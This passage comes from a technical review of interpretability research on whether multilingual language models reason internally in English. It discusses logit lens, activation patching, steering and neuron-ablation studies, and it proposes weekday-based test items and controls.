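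Neither study shows that a correct answer always involves the intermediate step. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) extends two English question sets to French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese and reports that models can answer a two-step question without solving its parts. A missing intermediate word may therefore mean that the model skipped the intermediate step.

Applying the logit lens only to the last token of a question might also miss the intermediate answer. In a model trained on two-step questions, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that this answer was already highly probable by layer 5 at the token for the first relation, such as "country of citizenship".

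Documents in different languages would allow a stricter test. *XHotpotQA* (2026) separately varies the languages of the question, the passage with the intermediate answer and the passage with the final answer. If the question is in German and both passages are in Chinese, an English word for the intermediate answer can't come directly from the text. The names still need checking, since "Australia" is spelled the same in English and Spanish. "Germany" is a better choice because it differs clearly from "Deutschland", "Alemania" and "德国".

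### Making a reasoning item reveal its language

An ordinary arithmetic problem can be given a non-numerical answer by adding a last step that converts the number to a word. The possible answers should be a small, fixed set of words that don't appear in the question, so the model can't copy them.

| Answer or hidden step | Example in German and English | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Spelled-out number | acht / eight | The model may calculate with digits and only then choose a word, so track "8" too |
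| Weekday | Donnerstag / Thursday | Chinese weekdays are numbered, and five of the seven Swahili ones begin with "Juma" |
| Object or country | Deutschland / Germany | Many names look alike, and a model may know the fact in only one language |
| Label | negativ / negative | Similar spelling, and guessing succeeds half the time if there are two labels |

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More from Less*, chose tasks with fixed labels for their lens analysis, such as classifying product reviews as positive or negative. The English-centred Mistral-7B was right 58% of the time in Swahili before any extra training. A model that could classify only 16% of the reviews and guessed the rest at random would get the same score. Random guesses would be right only one time in seven if the answer were a day of the week.

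#### An illustration

The following item is invented. It extends the tennis-ball problem by one step:

> Roger hat 5 Tennisbälle. Er kauft noch 2 Dosen mit je 3 Tennisbällen. Ab Montag verliert er jeden Tag einen Ball. An welchem Wochentag verliert er den letzten?

Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. Starting on Monday, he loses one ball a day. The problem is to find the weekday on which he loses the last one. He has 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 balls, so he loses the last one ten days after the first Monday, on a Thursday (Donnerstag).

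A second version changes only the first number. Roger starts with 3 balls, has 9 in total, and loses the last one on a Tuesday (Dienstag). The two versions are the same length, and in each language the two answers begin with the same letter. A few solved examples in German, with other weekdays as answers, make the model reply with the weekday alone.

The researcher applies the lens to the last token before the answer. Suppose that one middle layer gives these probabilities:

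| | Thursday | Tuesday | Donnerstag | Dienstag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 balls (answer: Thursday) | 12% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| 3 balls (answer: Tuesday) | 5% | 12% | 3% | 4% |

English weekdays have higher probabilities throughout, but this alone could reflect how common the words are. What matters is how far the calculation shifts the balance between the two days:

$$C_{en} = \ln\frac{P_5(\text{Thursday})}{P_5(\text{Tuesday})} - \ln\frac{P_3(\text{Thursday})}{P_3(\text{Tuesday})} = (u_{Thu} - u_{Tue}) \cdot (\hat{h}_5 - \hat{h}_3)$$

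Here $\hat{h}_5$ and $\hat{h}_3$ are the normalised hidden states for the two versions, and $u$ is a word's row in the output matrix. The result is 1.75 for English and 0.58 for German. A general preference for English words, or for weekdays, cancels out. The measure is still biased towards English if the vectors for the two English words lie further apart than those for the two German ones, but dividing by the length of $u_{Thu} - u_{Tue}$ corrects for that.

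If English still leads after this correction, over many such pairs, the result favours one of the two English hypotheses, though the lens can't distinguish between them. Testing French (jeudi, mardi) and Spanish (jueves, martes) would also be useful. If they score about as high as English, the lens is probably detecting a shared concept. If no weekday in any language responds to the calculation until the last layers, the model may be counting days as numbers, and the test would not show which language it reasons in.

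*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) suggests also ranking the answer choices separately in each language at each layer. A researcher could record the layer at which the correct day first ranks highest among the seven English weekdays, and do the same for the German ones. Each ranking contains words from only one language, so English words are never ranked against German ones.

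The weekday can also be kept out of the answer by adding another step to the question. For example, the question could say that a shop closes at 8 from Wednesday to Friday and at 6 on other days, then ask when it closes on the day Roger loses his last ball. The answer for the first version is 8, and "Thursday" is only a hidden step. A numeral answer helps because the model has no German word to prepare for output. However, guessing between 6 and 8 succeeds half the time, so the item should count as solved only if the model solves several versions with different starting numbers.

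These items must be easy enough for the model to solve without written steps, but the extra step makes them harder than the MGSM problems they come from. A pilot run should therefore start with one-step versions ("Today is Monday. What day is it in 10 days?") and add the arithmetic only if the model can solve those.

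## Testing with patching and other interventions

When the logit lens shows "Thursday" in the middle of a German calculation, the model may not be using that word, because later layers may depend on other parts of the hidden state. To find out, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was using something in that state, but whether the result shows that it was using English depends on what the researcher replaced and where the replacement came from.

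### Swapping a concept between two translation tasks

Dumas and colleagues patched hidden states between two word-translation prompts that differ in both concept and language. In their example, the source prompt gives five solved German–Italian translations and then "Buch" (book), so the right answer is "libro". The target prompt gives five French–Chinese translations and then "citron" (lemon), so the right answer is 柠檬. They copied the state at the last token of the source prompt into the last token of the target prompt, one layer at a time, and tracked four possible answers. These were the results for Llama 2 7B, averaged over 200 prompt pairs:

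| Likeliest answer | What the patch transferred | Layers patched |
|---|---|---|
| 柠檬 (lemon, in Chinese) | Nothing that changed the answer | 0–11 |
| limone (lemon, in Italian) | The output language | 12–16 |
| libro (book, in Italian) | The output language and the concept | 17–31 |
| 书 (book, in Chinese) | The concept alone | None |

At this position, the model seems to determine the output language before it retrieves the concept. A state copied at layer 14 already encodes Italian as the output language, but later layers still retrieve "lemon" from the French word, which the patch left unchanged.

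The early layers needed a separate check because a patch can have no effect for several reasons. Dumas and colleagues used source prompts with the same layout but random words in random languages, which made the task impossible. Copying states from these prompts did not reduce accuracy up to layer 11, so the last token apparently holds no information about the translation task before then. Copying states from a prompt without any examples reduced accuracy from layer 4 onwards, so the early states do contain some information about the layout.

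The order may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual recall in which the concept came before the language.

These results don't show whether the model keeps concept and language separate or entangles them. Either way, it should be possible to transfer a concept without its language by patching an earlier position. Dumas and colleagues therefore copied the states at the last token of "Buch" into the last token of "citron", at a given layer and all later ones. They included the later layers because the last token of the prompt draws information from the word over several layers. The model gave 书 a very high probability when the patch began anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15. Patches that began later had little effect, presumably because the prompt's last token already had the information from "citron".

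### Averaging the concept over languages

To decide between these possibilities, Dumas and colleagues used the averaging test described earlier, but with five source prompts for the same concept instead of the single German one. The words to translate were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the requested outputs were in Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. With the average, the probability of the correct Chinese word rose rather than fell.

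Dumas and colleagues ran a control to check whether averaging helped only by smoothing out quirks of individual prompts. They averaged five German–Italian prompts with different solved examples, and this brought no improvement, so the gain came from combining languages. They compare it to a majority vote in which the languages correct one another's errors. They found the same gain in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

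However, one of the five source words was in Chinese, the same language as the requested answer. The average for "book" therefore included a state from 书 itself, which may have let the model partly copy the answer. Leaving out the Chinese source would show how much this affected the result.

At least one version of their definition task avoids this problem. The prompt lists English words with short definitions, and the researchers replaced the states for the last word with the average of the states for another concept in Italian, Finnish, Spanish and Korean prompts. Llama 2 7B then wrote an English definition of that concept. These definitions scored about as well as those from ordinary prompting, or better, on an automatic similarity measure. The model had to write several words, so the average must contain more than the first token of a translation.

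The result counts against separate pathways, but a neutral concept, an English-biased one and even a lexical pivot could all survive the averaging.

English vectors may have worked best in Schut and colleagues' steering tests only because they contain less random error. Comparing a vector averaged over five other languages with one averaged over five English prompts would help test this. If the first worked as well as the second, the difference in random error would be the likelier explanation.

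### Steering with English words

Wu and colleagues tested whether English words could influence text in other languages. They took the difference between Llama 3's hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the states at the start of a Spanish or Chinese text, which the model then continued. They repeated this with "Bueno" and "Malo" for Spanish and 好 and 坏 for Chinese, using 1,000 opening passages per language.

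The English words changed the sentiment of the continuations about as effectively as words in the language of the text, and did little damage to fluency or relevance. For one steering direction in Spanish, perplexity (a measure of disfluency) rose from 7.35 to 8.75 with the English words and to 10.54 with the Spanish ones, but the variation between runs was too large for this difference to mean much. If English and Spanish words work equally well, the model probably uses a representation of good and bad that is shared across languages. If English had a privileged role, the English words should work clearly better.

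Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is closer to reasoning. Given "4=1+", Llama 3 normally continues with "3". The researchers made a steering vector from states in which the model was about to write "three" or "two" in an English sentence, such as "Eight equals to five plus". To lower the next number by one, they added the vector at the plus sign, at layer 25 in Llama 3 and layer 30 in Llama 2. At the best steering strengths, the model wrote "2" and then corrected the sum by adding "+1" in over 90% of 846 cases.

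Wu and colleagues infer that the intervention changed the model's reasoning as well as its next word. But once "2" is in the text, "4=1+2" is incomplete, so the model might add "+1" however the 2 got there. The change to "2" is more informative, because a vector from English number words changed a numeral, which suggests that number words and numerals share a representation of quantity. To show that this representation is English, the researchers would have to compare the English vector with vectors from "drei" and "zwei", or from the numerals themselves.

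### Switching off language-specific neurons

Removing part of a model can show whether the model depends on that part. In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose that models turn a question into English, solve it in English and convert the answer back. To test this, they measured how much each neuron (one row or column of a weight matrix) changed a layer's output. They called a neuron specific to a language if it was important for every document in a sample of that language.

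In Vicuna 7B, a chat model based on Llama 2, disabling about 0.13% of the neurons in this way reduced the average summarisation score across four languages from 26.6 to 0.37. Disabling the same number of random neurons gave a score of 26.7. The selected neurons are clearly important, but the drop doesn't show how the model reasons, because a model that can no longer write Chinese can't produce a Chinese summary whatever language it reasons in.

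They then disabled neurons in different parts of Vicuna and Mistral 7B and tested both models on MGSM. They divided the layers into an early "understanding" group, a middle "task-solving" group and a late "generation" group. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for English and then averaged over German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian.

| Disabled neurons | Vicuna | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
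| None | 20.4 / 13.2 | 46.0 / 26.3 |
| Random, all layers | 19.6 / 12.5 | 45.2 / 26.8 |
| Random, task-solving layers | 18.4 / 12.2 | 39.2 / 24.0 |
| Language-specific, task-solving layers | 7.2 / 3.4 | 38.2 / 18.4 |
| Language-specific, understanding and generation layers | 18.1 / 8.3 | 44.0 / 18.1 |
| Language-specific, everywhere except attention in the task-solving layers | 19.0 / 7.8 | 46.2 / 18.3 |

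The last two rows fit their proposal, because accuracy hardly changes in English but drops by about five to eight points in the other languages. These results fit a language-neutral representation equally well, because a model with one would also need language-specific neurons to read and write German.

The task-solving rows are more relevant, but the results differ between the two models. In Vicuna, disabling language-specific neurons in these layers did much more damage than disabling random ones, both in English and in the other languages. In Mistral, disabling random neurons in the same layers lowered the English score by 6.8 points, and disabling language-specific ones lowered it by only one point more. In the other languages, the extra loss was 5.6 points. If Mistral solved every problem in English in these layers, we would not expect the extra damage to fall mostly on the other languages.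 Zhao and colleagues also attribute English reasoning specifically to the attention components, but they did not test disabling only the language-specific neurons in those components.

Other studies of this kind also find both shared and language-specific parts. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) reports that disabling a language's neurons mainly harms that language, although Chinese and Japanese affect each other. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) used only English prompts to find neurons that handle a particular kind of fact. Disabling 3,000 of them in a 7-billion-parameter model also lowered accuracy on those facts in nearly all of the five other languages tested. The paper considers this consistent with translation into English inside the model. But English prompts would also find neurons that all languages share without translation, so the test needs a second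 run that finds the neurons with, say, German prompts.

### One circuit for three languages

A 2025 circuit study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku examined how the model gives the opposite of "small" when prompted in English, French and Chinese. The researchers used a separately trained component to break the model's activations into *features*, patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as antonyms or text in French. They then traced which features influenced the answer.

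The circuits for the three prompts were very similar. Features for "antonym" and "small" activated features for "large", while other features represented the language and helped select "large", "grand" or 大. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the circuit, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three simplified diagrams.

The researchers tested each part by replacing its features:

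| Replaced part | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Synonym" features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Word | "Hot" features from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Features for another language | The answer in that other language |

The first replacement used "synonym" features at six times their normal strength. An intervention this strong may have side effects, but the answer switched at about four times the normal strength in all three languages, as we would expect if they share a mechanism. The first two replacements used features from English prompts only. It would be useful to test whether features from Chinese prompts can change English answers, because a mechanism centred on English might work better in one direction than the other.

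The researchers also found that the shared "large" features often had stronger direct connections to the English output word than to the French or Chinese one. French and Chinese relied more on additional features for saying a particular word in a particular language. The researchers concluded that the representation is multilingual, with English as its default output.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses a similar method on models trained for the study with different shares of English. Shared representations formed even in models without a dominant language, so sharing doesn't depend on English. Changing a small set of features in the final layers was enough to change the output language.

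### Is English the default at an earlier stage?

Qian and Scherrer ran the most recent test of when language and content become transferable. They selected sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the last token's state from the good run into the bad one. They compared states from the same sentence with three alternatives: states from a different sentence, an average over all good runs, and a single steering vector.

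| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Patch can switch the output to English | Layer 16 | Layer 18 | Layer 13 |
| Patch can transfer the sentence's content | Layer 17 | Layer 19 | Layer 14 |
| Patch can begin to switch between closely related languages | Layer 24 | Layer 28 | Layer 24 |

In Gemma, the average state and the steering vector switched the output to English about as well as the individual states did. From layer 17 onward, the state from the same sentence improved the translation, while a state from another sentence made it worse. The transition was more gradual in Llama.

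Qian and Scherrer call the first stage a default English signal. But the good runs were translating into English, so their states may simply have contained the instruction to write English. The evidence for a default comes from comparing target languages. In the early group, 68% to 94% of outputs switched, depending on the language pair. The switches from Khmer to Chinese and from Nynorsk to Swedish happened later, in 44% and 12% of outputs respectively.

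The early group may include languages other than English. Qian and Scherrer describe it as English or other high-resource languages in the Latin alphabet. In Dumas and colleagues' word task, Italian could replace Chinese from layer 12 of Llama 2 7B, which is also early. Comparing English with Italian, French and Spanish as targets on the same sentences would show whether English has an advantage beyond being common and written in Latin letters.

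Their attempt to find individual features for the switch to English failed. Adding and removing the three to seven most relevant features per layer produced English in at most 5% of outputs, compared with 76% to 97% when they used whole states. A single steering vector also caused the switch, so the model did represent it in a simple form that the features didn't capture. A failed intervention on features is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use English.

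### How both findings can hold

The interventions are stronger evidence for concepts shared across languages than for reasoning in English. A concept's representations can be averaged across several languages and still work, and replacing a concept or an operation has the expected effect in other languages. The evidence that English has a privileged role comes from Schut and colleagues' steering results, English's stronger output connections in Claude, and perhaps the early switch to English in Gemma.

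These findings are compatible if the concept is shared but leads to English words more readily. Suppose that the score of each output word is the sum of a part from the concept and a part from the language features, and that the latter take effect only in the last layers. With invented numbers for a Chinese prompt:

| Word | From the concept | From the language features | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
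| large | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 大 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

In the middle layers, only the concept's part is present. The logit lens would then make "large" $e^{3-1} \approx 7$ times as likely as 大, although the final answer is Chinese. Patching in the same concept from a French run would change nothing. The lens result (English first) and the patching result (a shared concept) would therefore both be correct.

Like the logit lens results, these scores don't show whether the concept itself is neutral or biased towards English. Swapping simple concepts such as "book" or "large" can't show this either, because all the languages tested have an equivalent word.

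### Why patching is harder on MGSM problems

Most of these experiments use short prompts in which one position holds the concept. In an MGSM problem, the relevant information is spread over several sentences, and the words in two language versions don't line up. In the tennis-ball problem, the number of balls per can is the fourth word of "Each can has 3 tennis balls" and the fifth of "In jeder Dose sind 3 Tennisbälle". Copying states by position would replace the German state for "3" with the English state for "tennis".

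A researcher can match the "3" in English to the "3" in another language by hand, but the surrounding words still differ. The English state for "3" can contain information only from the words before it. In the other language, the object might come before the number, so the state for "3" would already include information about the object. *Lost in Reordering* (2026), which faces a related problem within one language, patches Hindi and Malayalam reasoning questions by word category and finds that patches between layers 5 and 25 restore correct answers best. Grouping words by their role could also work across languages, although the items in a category such as "number" would still have to be matched one by one.

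Redundancy is a bigger obstacle. In the early layers, the model can copy the "3" into the states at later words. If a researcher replaces the state at "3" in layer 15, the model may still solve the original problem from those copies, so the patch has no effect even though the model needed the number. Written reasoning makes this worse, because the text may contain "2 × 3 = 6" and the model can recalculate the result from any part of it.

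Replacing the states at every position avoids this, but it effectively gives the model a different problem. Replacing only the final state in a late layer is also limited, because that state may already contain the finished answer, and a successful patch may then show only that the model can copy a number.

### Workable designs

Patching at the final token is the simplest option. Both prompts should end with equivalent text, such as "Answer:" and "Antwort:", so that their final tokens have the same function. Qian and Scherrer used this approach for reading questions. The researcher should patch one layer at a time and look for the earliest layer at which the patch transfers the answer. If a patch fails, the information may still be present at other positions.

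The source and target should also differ in one number, so that their answers differ. Suppose the English source has 5 tennis balls and the answer 11, and the German target has 3 tennis balls and the answer 9. If the German run's answer changes from 9 to 11, the change must come from the patch. Using the same problem in both runs would not show this, because the correct answer would be the same in both.

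Neither design shows whether the languages share the calculation or only its result. Short two-step templates are better suited to testing this. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) combines tasks that share a first step and differ in the second, such as finding an antonym and then translating it into Spanish or German. If a patch transfers only the intermediate value, the target run should apply its own second step to it. In one of the study's number tasks, patching mainly increased the probability of the source run's final answer, so researchers have to check whether the patch transferred that answer instead.

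The same idea works with weekdays. In this invented example, the source is French and the target German:

- Source: "1 + 2 jours après lundi, c'est" (1 + 2 days after Monday is), with the answer jeudi (Thursday).
- Target: "2 + 3 Tage nach Dienstag ist" (2 + 3 days after Tuesday is), with the answer Sonntag (Sunday).

The researcher copies the state at "jours" into the position of "Tage". The state can't contain Monday, because the model reads from left to right and "lundi" comes later. It may contain the sum, which is 3.

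| Patched position | Answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Tage | Sonntag | The patch had no effect |
| Tage | Freitag (Friday) | The model counted 3 days from its own Tuesday |
| Final token | Donnerstag (Thursday) | The patch transferred the finished answer, and the model put it into German |
| Final token | jeudi | The patch transferred the answer and the output language |

"Freitag" (Friday) is the most informative answer because it is wrong for both prompts. The model can only reach it by combining the French sum with the German starting day. The patch might have transferred the two numbers instead of their sum, and a source with a minus sign, such as "5 − 2 jours", helps to check this. A patch that transfers the result still leads to Friday, but one that transfers only 5 and 2 would lead the model to add them, as in the German prompt, and answer Tuesday.

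If the answer stays "Sonntag", the model may have recalculated the sum from "2 + 3", which is still in the German text. The researcher can then also replace the states at the numbers from a middle layer onwards, or choose a model that calculates the sum earlier.

### Measuring the effect

Counting changed answers misses partial effects. A more sensitive measure uses the difference between two scores, here $D = \text{score}(\text{Freitag}) - \text{score}(\text{Sonntag})$. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, with groups of French and English words in place of the weekdays. The share of the possible change that a patch achieves is

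$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{reference}} - D_{\text{target}}}$$

The reference is an ordinary German run with the new sum, "1 + 2 Tage nach Dienstag ist". If $D$ is −4 in the unpatched target run, 4 in the reference run and 2 after the patch, then $R$ is 6/8, or 75%. A score near 100% means the patch works about as well as changing the German text.

### Controls

A single successful patch from English to German can't show that English is special. The researcher needs the same measurement for several sources, with the target prompt unchanged:

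| Source | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| German, with the new sum | How well patching works without a change of language |
| French, Spanish and Chinese, with the new sum | Whether any language works as well as English |
| English, with the same sum as the target | Damage from the patch itself, since the answer should stay the same |
| An unrelated problem | A general boost or a change of output language |
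| A random vector of the same length | The effect of disturbing the state at all |

Omitting the control patch from an unrelated problem can change the conclusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) inserted activations from runs with written reasoning into runs on 32 SVAMP problems. Activations from the same problem helped most, but those from other problems also helped noticeably, while random activations did not. Only the additional improvement from same-problem patches is evidence that content was transferred.

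For latent English, the most important comparison is between English and third languages. If $R$ is 80% with a German source, 78% with an English one and about 75% with French and Spanish ones, the languages share a representation of the sum and English has no special role. If $R$ is 78% with English but only 40% with French and Spanish, English may be privileged, or the model may represent the sum less precisely in French and Spanish. As with steering vectors, averaging over many French prompts with the same sum would help to distinguish these explanations. All sources should come from runs that the model solved, because a misread French question could lower $R$ for French and look like evidence for English.

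These tests show that a state is sufficient to change the answer. Testing whether the model needs English-like content requires removing that content. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls a set of features sufficient if activating it improves reasoning in a low-resource language, and necessary if suppressing it harms reasoning in a high-resource one. For latent English, both tests should use the same language, because showing that suppressing a feature harms English reasoning doesn't show that Swahili reasoning depends on it.

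In the weekday task, a researcher could take the direction that separates "Friday" from "Sunday" in the output matrix and remove it from the middle layers during a German run. If the model used the English words, removing this direction should make it confuse Freitag with Sonntag more often than removing the corresponding French or Spanish direction would. The directions for different languages may overlap, so the researcher should also run a test that removes only the part of the English direction orthogonal to the others.
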